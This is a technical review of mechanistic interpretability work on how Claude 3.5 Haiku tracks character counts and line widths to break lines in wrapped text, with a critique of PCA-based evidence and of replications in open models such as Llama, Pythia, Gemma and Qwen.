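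Anyone repeating the work now knows what to look for and where, so they can do without a feature dictionary. Todd and colleagues, for example, went straight to linear probes, averages and an ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. But this approach tests only for the quantities that Haiku uses. If another model tracked the number of tokens in each line and multiplied it by an average token length, a character-count probe could still score fairly well on that model, because the two counts rise together. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to compare lines with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters.

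A team can also miss a quantity by probing the wrong tokens. Probes for line width might find nothing on tokens in the middle of a line, even in Haiku. We would give a negative result much more weight if the team had checked newline tokens with a method that can detect curves.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders have neither Haiku's weights nor the crosscoder trained on it, so they cannot recompute any of the figures above. They could once send Haiku wrapped text through Anthropic's API and see where it broke the lines. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.5 Haiku from that API on February 19, 2026, about four months after the study appeared. Anthropic's partners set their own retirement dates on their cloud platforms. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again, so a rerun outside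 the company may eventually be possible.

Some open questions would be easy to settle with access to the activations. A researcher could calculate the 150 averages separately for each line width to see how much the upper end of the curve reflects the character count itself, and how much it reflects the wide, nearly full lines on which high counts occur. They could also check how many features narrowly missed selection for the group of ten, or whether six dimensions would still account for 95% of the variance in source code or email.

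Gurnee and colleagues also omit details that would help other teams compare Haiku with open models. They don't name their prose collection or give Haiku's number of layers, residual stream size or method of encoding position, and they describe the location of later features only as a fraction of the model's depth. Another team can follow the recipe for the dataset, but it cannot choose an open model to match Haiku's architecture. If the curve has a different number of dimensions in an open model, or first appears at a different depth, outsiders will have trouble determining why.

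## Interventions that test the line-breaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Probes and averages can show that Haiku's activations contain a character count, but not that the model uses it to break lines. Gurnee and colleagues therefore traced the calculation through individual attention heads. They also altered some of the intermediate quantities and checked whether Haiku's predictions changed.

The researchers started from the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt. In this graph, features for the current character count and for the width of the previous line both activate features for the approaching end of the line. These combine with features for the expected word, "aluminum", to make a newline more likely. The graph describes only one prompt, and the researchers used it mainly to decide where to look. The rest of their account relies on the model's weights, average activations over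 many texts, and a small number of interventions.

### How attention heads count characters

To explain the idea, Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy model in which one attention head does all the counting. By default, the head puts all its attention on the last newline, which contributes nothing to its output. Each token after the newline takes a small share α of the attention and contributes a vector u multiplied by the token's length. After j tokens with lengths ℓ₁ to ℓ_j, the head's output is

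α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_j)u

The sum in parentheses is the character count, so the output is proportional to it. With α = 0.05, for example, tokens of 5, 4 and 7 characters produce 0.8u. But the attention on the newline reaches zero after 1/α tokens, or 20 in this example, so a single head can't count all the characters in a longer line.

Haiku's heads use the last newline in a similar way, as a resting point for attention (an "attention sink"), but each head covers only part of the line. For the first few tokens, a head attends only to the newline. It then gradually shifts its attention to recent tokens, at a different distance from the newline in each head.

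The amount of attention still on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head's output converts this to characters, using an average of about four per token, and adjusts for whether the tokens the head attends to are longer or shorter than average.

The paper works through one layer 0 head, L0H1, which attends to the newline for about the first four tokens. During that time, its output favors counts of 5–20 and works against counts of 30–80, because three typical tokens come to about 15 characters. Once its attention has left the newline completely, its output favors a count of about 40, or eight tokens of five characters each. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, the output shifts toward counts of 10–35. If they have five or more, it shifts toward counts above 40. (The paper puts the average token length at 4, 4.5 and 5 characters in different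 places, so these figures are only approximate.)

The output of each layer 0 head lies close to a straight line in the main directions of the count probes. The heads' outputs change at different points in the text line, so their sum follows a curve. Layer 1 heads make a similar calculation but can also use layer 0's estimate, which seems to make the count more precise.

The researchers predicted the character count by comparing the heads' summed outputs with the probe vector for each count and choosing the count with the highest score. Predictions from five layer 0 heads had an R² of 0.93, and those from eleven heads in the first two layers had an R² of 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical errors would be about 11 and 7.5 characters.

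These figures describe what the heads add to the residual stream. The paper reports no experiment that disables the heads to see whether the count disappears, so other components might be able to compensate for their loss. The researchers left out the MLPs because attention heads affect the count representation four times as much, but the MLPs' share is still noticeable. The heads start from the number of tokens, and the paper doesn't report how well that number predicts the character count without correction.

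### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count with an ablation. They took the top principal components of the average activations for each count and set the activations to zero along those directions in one early layer. They measured the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline.

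The random subspace is a fairly weak control. A few random directions in a high-dimensional residual stream hold very little of the variation in the activations, so removing them should do almost nothing. The difference between newlines and other tokens is more convincing, because general damage to the model would have raised the loss on both. But the ablation doesn't establish what the subspace represents. The result could have been the same if those directions held the number of tokens since the last newline, or a general signal that the line is nearly full.

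Another experiment replaced the count instead of removing it. At "called", the last word of the aluminum prompt, the character count is 42. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count, c:

a_patched = a_original − μ_original + μ_c

They did this in three adjacent early layers, at "called" and at the word before it, "also". To keep the two words consistent, they gave "also" a count 6 lower than the count for "called", though the true difference is 7, including the space. In one version they replaced the whole average vector, and in another they replaced only the part within the six-dimensional count subspace.

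"Aluminum." needs ten characters, so if the mechanism is right, Haiku should predict the word in a document with 50-character lines when c is 40 or less, and a newline when c is higher. Since the completed lines are consistent with any width from 49 to 52, the switch could come anywhere from 39 to 42. Altering only the six-dimensional part changed Haiku's line-breaking behavior.

This intervention is stronger evidence than the ablation because it sets the count to a specific value instead of destroying it. But the researchers describe it for only one prompt. The averages for two counts also differ in ways other than the number of characters. For example, a token with a count of 30 usually has fewer tokens before it on the line than one with a count of 42. Averaging over lines with equal numbers of tokens would avoid this problem.

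More generally, earlier studies warned that substitutions of this kind can produce illusory effects or put a model into states outside its normal range, as Todd and colleagues note. Consistent results over many prompts and line widths would reduce this concern.

### How boundary heads compare the count with the width

Haiku also has to compare the character count with the line width. The attribution graph led the researchers to an attention head, which they call a boundary head, that activates features for the approaching end of the line. At each token, the head's query depends on the character count, and its keys at earlier newlines depend on the widths of the lines that ended there. The head attends strongly to a newline when the count is slightly less than the width.

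A simplified example shows why this is easier with a curve. Suppose Haiku represented both quantities along straight lines, with the vector i·u for a count of i and k·v for a width of k. The head's score would then be proportional to i × k. As the count increased, the score could only rise or fall steadily, so it could not peak shortly before the end of the line.

Now suppose that both quantities lie on a circle, with count i at the angle φi and width k at the angle φk. If the head rotates the count by a further φε, its score is proportional to

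cos(φ(i + ε − k))

The score is highest when ε characters remain (k = i + ε). A head with ε = 8 would respond most strongly at "called" in the aluminum prompt, where the count is 42 and the width is 50. It would respond just as strongly at a count of 82 in a document 90 characters wide.

Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found a similar rotation in the boundary head's weights. They multiplied the count probes by the head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix. They report that this raises the maximum cosine similarity between count and width vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1, and that each count then matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

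A single boundary head's output isn't enough to measure the remaining space. One head, labeled head 0 in the paper, has about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets. Head 0's output changes most when 0–10 or 15–20 characters remain, head 1's when 10–20 remain, and head 2's when 5–15 remain. The sum of the three outputs follows a two-dimensional curve on which the different numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

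Haiku has several such sets of heads in different layers, usually about three heads per set. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist, which supports their geometric explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated both experiments on the two-dimensional subspace that represents the result of the comparison, the number of characters remaining. Removing this subspace also had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. In the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average for the true value, 8, with the averages for other values, this time only at the last token, and this also changed the newline prediction.

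These results are good evidence that later layers use the estimate of characters remaining, but they don't establish that the boundary heads supply it. The evidence for the heads' role comes from their weights, attention and outputs, and the paper reports no experiment that disables the heads.

The count might also affect the newline prediction by a route that bypasses the boundary heads. A researcher could test this by replacing the count while holding the heads' outputs at their original values. If the count acts mainly through these heads, the newline prediction should hardly change.

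### How Haiku might combine several lines

The boundary heads need a line width, and a document usually contains several completed lines of different lengths. Haiku seems to measure each completed line much as it measures the current one, but with a partly different set of heads. The researchers think the heads differ because the current token is itself a newline, so the usual way of attending to the last newline needs some modification.

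Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model estimates line width from the longest line or from an average that favors recent lines. The choice can affect where a line should break. In the Gettysburg example, the first four lines have 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters. The longest has 40, which is also the true width, while an average that gives each line half the weight of the next is about 37.7. If the current line had 36 characters, a word that needed three more would fit within a width of 40 but not 37.7. A researcher could look for such cases, or replace the activations at one newline at a time to see how much each line matters.

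### Deciding whether the next word fits

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature responds when the next word would run past the end of the line. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two largest inputs are a feature for predicting "aluminum" and a feature that a boundary head activates.

Gurnee and colleagues call this feature a break predictor. They also found break suppressors, which make a newline less likely when the next token would only just fit. Some features of both kinds reduce the probability of long tokens in general. This is useful when Haiku mispredicts the next word, because whatever comes next on the line must still be short enough to fit.

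Haiku could decide whether to start a new line simply by using the plane that separates tokens that fit on the line from those that don't. The plane has an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for random scores, but AUC is not the share of correct decisions. Because most tokens don't come right before a newline, a score with this AUC can still produce many false alarms at a particular cutoff.

The plane describes average activations, so it shows only that a simple decision is possible. The paper reports no experiment that changes only the represented length of the next word. The aluminum and tin prompts come close, since they differ only in the atomic number, but that number changes which word is expected as well as its length.

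Words with several tokens are harder to explain. Suppose a tokenizer splits "aluminum" into "alum" and "inum", and eight characters remain on the line. With its space, the whole word needs nine characters but the first token needs only five, so a comparison based on the next token alone would wrongly indicate that the word fits. Haiku must therefore have some additional way of handling such words, which the researchers could not identify.

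The researchers also didn't study how Haiku predicts the next token when several words of different lengths are plausible. One simple method would be to give the newline the combined probability of all the words that are too long, and leave the other words with the probabilities they have in unwrapped text. Haiku doesn't seem to do this. When the researchers compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same prompt without newlines, the two distributions were quite different.

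### Strings that distract the counting heads

The remaining test changes the text instead of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues examined the important counting heads on a wider range of documents and noticed that some behaved differently in git diffs, which record changes to source code. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended to the string @@ instead. This string is a delimiter, and a useful line count might start there.

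The researchers then inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. The heads also attended to @@ there, and the insertion disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt.

To test whether any odd insertion would disrupt the newline prediction, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same two positions. Half of the strings repeated a single character. Most of the 180 had a moderate effect and left the newline as the most likely token. A few, including `@@`, `||` and `}}`, disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these look like code or delimiters. Strings that distracted the counting heads more tended to have larger effects.

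The effect also appears when the task is explicitly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. An inserted @@ can change which one Haiku selects as shorter, regardless of the order of the choices. But if the text after the @@ is longer than the alternative, Haiku selects the alternative. One would expect both results if Haiku measured the text from the @@ onward.

This test is persuasive partly because the researchers got the idea from what the heads do in git diffs and then found the effect in ordinary prose. But the correlation between attention and newline probability doesn't show that the change in attention causes all of the disruption. Strings that look like code might also shift Haiku's predictions toward those for a source file, where lines often end for reasons other than width. Researchers could separate these explanations by leaving @@ in the prompt and forcing the heads to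 keep their original attention pattern.

The direction of the effect also needs explaining. If Haiku restarts its count at an @@ on the current line, it will underestimate how full the line is, making a newline less likely. If it restarts at an @@ on a completed line, it may underestimate the line width, which would tend to make a newline more likely. The researchers measured attention and predictions, but not the resulting errors in the count and the width, so it remains unclear which effect is stronger.

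### Causal claims for a replication to test

Other teams have tested only parts of this mechanism outside Haiku. T-Tech reports no interventions, so its results are not direct evidence for or against the causal claims.

Todd and colleagues repeated the count ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the top three principal components at layer 5 raised the average line-breaking error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing a random subspace had no effect. But the result depended on how they chose the subspace. Removing three directions they had found with probes made little difference at widths up to 150, although the error grew at greater widths.

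The researchers also fine-tuned the model to break lines more accurately and copied only the improved count curve back into the original model. The average error over all widths fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. A model may therefore need its count subspace to break lines even if noise in that subspace isn't the main cause of its errors.

Dunefsky and colleagues studied a related task in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The prompt contains two random strings of equal length, and the model has to predict where a third one ends. They replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then usually predicted an end close to the shorter length. This is causal evidence that the delimiters store the target length.

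Three heads in layer 18 appear to compare this length with the current position, much as Haiku's boundary heads do. However, the evidence for this is observational, based on similarities between the heads' queries and keys. The task also differs from line breaking in wrapped prose, where the model has to allow for the length of the next word.

A full replication would have to test the following claims in a model that breaks lines reliably.

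| Causal claim | Evidence in Haiku | Test in another model |
|---|---|---|
| Early attention heads build the count from token lengths | Weights, attention patterns and outputs | Disable the heads and see whether both the count and the line breaks get worse, including on lines with equal numbers of tokens but different numbers of characters |
| Newline predictions depend on the count subspace | Ablation, compared with a random subspace | Repeat the ablation and add a control subspace that holds as much variance |
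| Changing the count changes where the line breaks | Substitution in the aluminum prompt | Substitute counts in many prompts and widths, and check whether the switch comes where the next word stops fitting |
| Newline tokens supply the line width | Features, probes and attention patterns | Exchange activations at newlines between documents of different widths, first at all newlines and then one at a time |
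| Boundary heads turn the count and the width into characters remaining | Weights, attention patterns and outputs | Disable the heads, then replace the count while holding their outputs fixed |
| Newline predictions depend on characters remaining | Ablation, and substitution in the aluminum prompt | Repeat both experiments across many prompts and widths |
| The model compares characters remaining with the length of the next word | Attribution graph, late features and separating plane | Change the represented word length while leaving the remaining space unchanged, and include words with several tokens |
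| Distracting the counting heads disrupts line breaking | Insertion of 180 two-character strings | Find strings that distract the second model's own heads, then restore the original attention and see whether the newline prediction recovers |

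## Why theory predicts a similar curve in different models

Other teams can look for Haiku's curve far more easily than they can test its causal role, and they have a theoretical reason to expect to find it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve is an efficient way to fit many ordered values into a few dimensions. If they are right, separately trained models could develop similar curves because they face the same constraint. However, PCA, the usual way of plotting such data, produces similar curves from almost any sequence that changes smoothly.

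### The capacity argument

If a model gave each of 150 character counts its own perpendicular direction, the counts would take up 150 dimensions of the residual stream, which also has to hold everything else the model tracks. This arrangement would also handle errors badly, because the vector for 42 would be no more similar to the vector for 43 than to the vector for 120.

At the other extreme, the model could use one direction and let the vector's length represent the count. The vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, unless the steps between counts were so small that noise hid them. Transformers also normalize their activations, which removes most differences in length. After normalization, points along a straight line span at most 180 degrees, or about 1.2 degrees per count if they are evenly spread.

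A curve in a few dimensions avoids both problems. All the vectors can have similar lengths, while those for neighboring counts point in similar directions and those for distant counts point in different ones. The ripples are bends into additional dimensions, which make the curve longer and leave more room between neighbors.

The theory allows the number of dimensions to vary. A quantity with a small range needs fewer dimensions, as with Haiku's representation of characters remaining. A model that counts less precisely than Haiku could also have a simpler curve without contradicting the theory.

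### Ringing in a small example

Suppose that eight values lie around a circle. Each should have a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to each of its two neighbors and 0 to the rest. The matrix of these similarities has the same pattern in every row, shifted by one place each time. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves around the circle, and here the eigenvalues are

λ_k = 1 + cos(2πk/8), for k = 0, 1, …, 7

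They are 2, 1.71 (twice), 1 (twice), 0.29 (twice) and 0. An exact solution therefore needs seven dimensions. If only five are available, the best approximation keeps the five largest eigenvalues, which add up to 7.41 of the total of 8. The similarity between values d places apart becomes

s(d) = [2 + 2(1.71)cos(2πd/8) + 2cos(4πd/8)] / 8

| Distance around the circle | Desired similarity | With five dimensions | With three dimensions |
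|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.18 |

With three dimensions, the values form a plain circle and the similarity falls steadily. With five, the similarity falls below zero and then rises again at the far side of the circle. The two extra dimensions add a wave that goes around twice, which makes the neighbors stand out more sharply but also causes this rebound. The rebound is called ringing, a term from signal processing, where building a sharp peak from too few waves leaves smaller waves on either side.

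Gurnee and colleagues use the same construction with 150 dimensions reduced to five. They report ringing in the similarities among Haiku's average vectors, among its probe vectors and among the directions of its character-count features. The ringing becomes stronger as the probes' peaks sharpen from layer to layer. The theory predicts this relationship, so it is better evidence than the shape of the curve at a single layer.

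The researchers also tested how well evenly spaced waves describe Haiku's curve. These Fourier components explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain as much as possible. Some shortfall is expected because Haiku's tuning curves widen as the count grows, whereas the Fourier construction treats every count alike.

### Points that attract their neighbors

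The eight-point example uses PCA to find the best approximation, but a trained model has no such step. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which the curve has to form by itself. They placed 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions and numbered them in a loop. Each point attracts the six points on each side of it in the numbering and repels all the others. The range of six roughly matches the error of Haiku's count probes.

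The points settle into a rippled curve, and a plot of their similarities shows two rings. Narrowing the range of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more. (The formula in the appendix doesn't quite match the description. It gives no force between third neighbors and repulsion from the fourth onward, so a rebuilt simulation might behave differently.)

In three dimensions, the result resembles the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues point out that similar shapes appear for different quantities, including colors, dates and years in language models, and that Gorton found ripples in the curve detectors of a vision network. These examples support the idea of a general constraint, but they also mean that the shape is weak evidence about how a model counts characters. The simulation is also limited because its forces are assumptions. It shows what happens if training pulls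 neighboring values together and pushes others apart, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction does this.

### Why a model might need the bends

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a complementary explanation based on what later layers can extract from a representation. Much of a transformer's computation consists of weighted sums. If later layers use only a value z, an arc in two dimensions is enough. If they use functions of z, such as z² and z³, the representation has to supply these along separate directions. In the paper's construction, extracting any polynomial of order p takes p + 2 dimensions.

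For example, the function −(z − 42)² = −z² + 84z − 1,764 peaks when the count z is 42. A weighted sum of the activations can produce this function only if they contain z² as well as z, which also shows why a response that peaks partway along a line of text requires a curve.

Modell and colleagues also ask what distances along a curve mean. They assume that each value corresponds to one direction and that nearby values correspond to nearby directions. They also assume that, for values a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity is some decreasing function g(d²). The squared distance between the two unit vectors is then 2 − 2g(d²), or approximately −2g′(0)d². Adding up many small steps gives their main theorem:

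length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × distance between the values

The theorem lets researchers compare models without relying on how a PCA plot looks. Modell and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small's representation of the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but their spacing did not match the calendar. A logarithmic scale of years before GPT-2's release in 2019 fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and measured distances. On this scale, 1989 and 1999 are more than four times as far apart as 1900 and 1910.

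The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the calendar scale had failed to fit, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The example still shows that order and spacing are separate questions. Two models could arrange character counts in the same order along a curve but give more room to different ranges of counts. The theory doesn't determine the spacing, which might depend on how often each model saw short and long lines in training.

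### Arches and waves without a mechanism

Statisticians have long known that ordered data can produce curves in plots like these. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) applied multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA, to the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. The analysis discounted large differences between voting records because small ones are more reliable. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

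Diaconis and colleagues proved that horseshoes of this kind arise when points lie along a line and the analysis uses accurate information only about nearby points. The resulting coordinates are sine and cosine waves. Psychologists call the pattern the Guttman effect, and it also appears when archaeologists put finds in order or ecologists compare species at different distances from a lake. The order along a horseshoe can be real, and in the voting data it broadly agreed with independent ratings of how liberal the members were, but the bend doesn't mean that politics has a second dimension.

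Even a random walk can produce a similar curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed a point that moves in random steps. In a long walk through a space with many more dimensions than steps, principal component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, and the point's coordinate on that component follows a cosine wave with k half-cycles. Plotting the first component against the second gives an arch, and adding the third gives a twisting curve.

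By this formula, six components capture about 91% of a random walk's variance, compared with 95% for Haiku's character-count averages. Three components capture 83%, compared with about 90% for GPT-2 small's position embeddings. So neither model's figure is remarkable by itself. Fourier components also fit Haiku's curve well, but this isn't distinctive because a random walk's principal components are Fourier waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar connection for physical systems that follow the same rules at every location.

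The problem also occurs in neuroscience, in data that more closely resemble tuning curves. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which many neurons have the same bell-shaped response, shifted slightly in time. PCA finds several wave-like components, although there is only one underlying response. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a broader demonstration by Shinn, who called such patterns phantom oscillations. They warn that very different datasets can yield similar components, so the components are weak evidence of how the data arose.

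Even if a second model tracked only the number of tokens since the last newline, PCA of its average activations at each character count could still produce a helix. This is a serious problem for replication, because a team could then report the same geometry as in Haiku for a model that doesn't count characters.

### What the artifact leaves unexplained

The capacity argument and the artifact rely on nearly the same mathematics. In both, similarity depends on how far apart two values are, and the largest components are waves. According to the capacity argument, the model never represents the smaller components strongly, whereas in the artifact, the researcher removes them by plotting only the first few components.

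Similarities between complete vectors can help tell these apart because calculating them doesn't require PCA. For a long random walk with its average subtracted, the inner product between points at fractions s and t of the way along, with s less than t, is proportional to 1/3 − t + (s² + t²)/2. This falls steadily as t increases, so the similarity never rises again after turning negative. It does rise again for Haiku's feature directions, which come from a dictionary that had no character-count labels. A pure random walk is therefore a poor explanation for Haiku's curve, although other smooth sequences could produce the same pattern.

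The interventions are stronger evidence. Replacing the count within the six-dimensional subspace changes where Haiku breaks a line, which a plotting artifact could not do. But this doesn't establish that the curved shape matters.

The boundary heads provide more direct evidence about the shape, because their weights align each count with a slightly larger line width. In the eight-point example, a linear map can move every value to the next by rotating the first pair of waves by 45 degrees and the second pair by 90 degrees. A linear map can also slide Haiku's curve along itself, which Gurnee and colleagues note is not possible for most strongly bent curves, including those from their own simulation.

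Some smooth curves might allow an approximate shift by accident, so the existence of a suitable map isn't enough. But a PCA artifact can't explain why a trained head performs the shift, because running PCA on the activations doesn't change the model's weights. Still, a single random head is a small control for a claim about specialization.

### Controls for a second model

The simplest control is to run the whole analysis on data with no counting mechanism. The data could be random sequences with as many points as the averages and the same similarity between neighbors, or activations from an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, on the same wrapped text. If six components capture about as much variance in either case, and the ringing is about as strong, the trained model's plot adds little evidence of a counting mechanism.

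Comparing lines with equal numbers of tokens but different numbers of characters can also help test whether a model counts characters. If it does, these positions should fall along the curve in order of character count, whereas they should lie close together if it tracks only tokens. The test should use individual tokens instead of averages, from texts not used to fit the curve.

A researcher could test whether the bend matters by replacing the model's count vector with the midpoint between the average vectors for 30 and 70, then comparing the effect with that of the actual average vector for 50. If the model reads the count along a straight line, the midpoint should make it behave as if the count were about 50. If the model uses the curve, the midpoint, which lies off the curve, should act more like an uncertain count or a mixture of 30 and 70.

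Finally, the attention-weight test should cover every head in the model. A few heads should align counts with line widths at consistent offsets across many widths. If many unrelated heads produce the same alignment, the shift would no longer be evidence for a shared mechanism.

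## Line breaking, probes and geometry in open models

Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech ran the broadest search for Haiku's counting curve in other models and self-published their results and code in February 2026. They measured how often models from several open-weight families break lines in the right place, how well a probe can read the character count, and what shape the average activations form. They also looked for position features in public sparse autoencoders. They did not alter activations or examine attention heads, so their results can help show whether a model holds a count, but not how it computes or uses one.

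### Text wrapped to a single width

The researchers used FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They kept documents that contained no newlines and would fill at least ten lines, sampled 1,000 of them, and wrapped each to 150 characters. They labeled every token with the number of characters since the last newline.

Gurnee and colleagues had used 28 line widths for Haiku. With only one width, the results would be the same whether a model tracked the character count, the number of characters remaining or the fraction of the line used. If every line can hold 150 characters, the number remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a linear probe that predicts one can predict the other equally well with the signs of its weights reversed. The fraction used is always the count divided by 150.

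A width of 150 characters is also unusually large, since hard-wrapped email and source code mostly use lines of about 70 to 80. Todd and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B makes larger errors on wider lines. The models in the survey might therefore do better at widths that are more common in their training data.

T-Tech's accuracy score is the share of line ends at which the model's most likely next token contains a newline. A second score adds up the probabilities of all tokens that contain a newline.

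Counting every token that contains a newline allows comparison between models with different tokenizers, but it also counts a double newline as correct, and a double newline usually marks a new paragraph. A model might predict one at the end of a sentence without tracking its position in the line. If sentences average 20 words, about one line end in 20 falls at the end of a sentence, so such predictions could explain part of a very low score but not a high one.

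### Which models break lines in the right place

| Family | Size | Accuracy at line ends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small to XL | 12.3–19.7% |
| Pythia | 160M | 36.1% |
| Pythia | 410M | 63.8% |
| Pythia | "1.8B" | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 | All sizes tested | 71.1–78.1% |
| Gemma 3 | All sizes tested | 63.9–75.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8% |

The Pythia suite has no 1.8B model, so the label "1.8B" is probably a mistake for 1.4B or 2.8B. T-Tech gives no accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, although that model is its main example in the rest of the work.

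Accuracy increases with model size up to a point. It rises by almost 28 percentage points between Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, then by less than 3 points at the next size reported. Qwen3-8B scores 62.5%, below the best model in its family.

The probabilities give a similar ranking. At line ends, GPT-2 models give newlines an average probability of 0.053 to 0.099, compared with 0.391 for Pythia-410m, 0.550 for Qwen3-8B and 0.575 for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen3-8B is more confident than Pythia-410m, although their accuracy is almost the same.

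The accuracy score also includes the first line break in each document, which no model could predict because there is no earlier line to show the line width. In a ten-line document, that is one break in nine. Since even Haiku needed a few lines of context, accuracy from the third line onward would be a fairer comparison than an average over all lines.

There is some evidence of line breaking in an even smaller model, Pythia-70m. Michaud and colleagues, whose study Gurnee and colleagues cite, clustered the model's predictions by their gradients. A gradient describes how each weight would have to change to improve a prediction, so predictions with similar gradients probably depend on similar parts of the model. One cluster was for newlines in fixed-width text, which suggests that Pythia-70m has learned something specific about wrapped text, but it doesn't show how often the model breaks lines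 correctly. Pythia-160m scores only 36.1% at a width of 150, so Pythia-70m may well do poorly at that width.

### Newlines in the wrong place

T-Tech's accuracy score covers only the places where a newline belongs, so a model that predicted a newline after every token would score 100%. The score also misses much less frequent errors that still matter. A 150-character line has about 30 tokens, so a model that wrongly ranked a newline first at 3% of the other tokens, independently each time, would break almost 60% of lines too early.

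Todd and colleagues wrapped 300 FineWeb documents to widths of up to 300 characters and recorded the first place on each line where Llama-3.1-8B predicted a newline. In 33.9% of cases, the model predicted a newline when the next word would still have fit. The average error was 32.9 characters with only one to three earlier lines in context, which again shows how much the result depends on context. Most errors were close to the correct position, so the model at least roughly tracks where the line should end.

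Researchers could apply this measure to GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Qwen without access to their activations. Until they do, the accuracy scores are good evidence that GPT-2 breaks lines badly, but weaker evidence that the other models break them reliably.

### Training data or position encoding

GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and an accuracy of 19.7%, while Pythia-410m is about a quarter of the size and 44 points more accurate. Sinii and Balagansky conclude that scale is not enough and that training data and exposure to formatted text seem to matter more. This is plausible because Pythia's training data, the Pile, includes source code, email and court opinions, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text extracted from web pages.

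But the two families also encode position differently. Counting the characters in a line depends on the distance from the last newline, so Pythia's rotary encoding might make the task easier to learn than GPT-2's absolute positions do.

EleutherAI's older GPT-Neo models could help separate these explanations because they have learned position embeddings and GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on the Pile. If they broke lines about as well as Pythia models of similar size, training data would be the likely explanation. If they did as badly as GPT-2, position encoding would become a serious candidate.

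### What the probe scores mean in characters

Sinii and Balagansky fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer of seven models. The table gives the layer with the highest R² in each model. The depths come from the models' published layer counts, and "GPT-2" is assumed to be the 12-layer small version. The typical errors assume counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. The last column shows what share of the variance among the average activations is captured by three principal components.

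| Model | Best layer | Depth | R² | Typical error | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 of 42 | 26% | 0.868 | 16 characters | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 of 36 | 14% | 0.852 | 17 characters | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 32 | 16% | 0.791 | 20 characters | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 of 12 | 25% | 0.744 | 22 characters | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 of 24 | 25% | 0.724 | 23 characters | 97.4% |
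| Gemma-3-4B | 18 of 34 | 53% | 0.491 | 31 characters | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 of 12 | 50% | 0.363 | 35 characters | 78.8% |

The conversion uses the standard deviation of the counts, which is 43.3 characters:

typical error = 43.3 × √(1 − R²)

Llama-3.1-8B's typical error of 20 characters is three or four English words, far too much to decide whether the next word fits.

Haiku's R² of 0.985 is much higher than the open models', and the difference in datasets doesn't explain the gap. If each of Haiku's 28 widths contributed the same number of tokens, the counts would have a standard deviation of about 33 characters, and the typical error would be about 4 characters. For a given error, R² is higher when the counts are more spread out, so T-Tech's wider spread should have raised the open models' R².

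These scores also don't establish that the open models count characters. Suppose that tokens average five characters, with a standard deviation of three, and that a model tracks only the number of tokens since the last newline. After n tokens, the best estimate of the number of characters since the newline is 5n, with a typical error of 3√n, or about 9.5 characters after 10 tokens and 16 after 30. Even so, these estimates would have an R² of about 0.93 over a 150-character line.

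No open model in the table scores that high, so an imperfect token counter could produce any of these results. The same calculation for Haiku's mixture of widths also gives about 0.93, well below Haiku's actual score. These token lengths are assumed, but anyone with the dataset could measure the real baseline by predicting the character count from the number of tokens. The survey would be much more informative if it listed that baseline next to each probe score.

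Todd and colleagues independently found nearly the same result in Llama-3.1-8B. Like T-Tech, they fitted linear probes on FineWeb text wrapped to 150 characters and got the best score at layer 5. Their three components captured 96.8% of the variance, compared with T-Tech's 97.1%. This is close to a direct replication, since they used the same weights and much the same method on a separate sample of documents.

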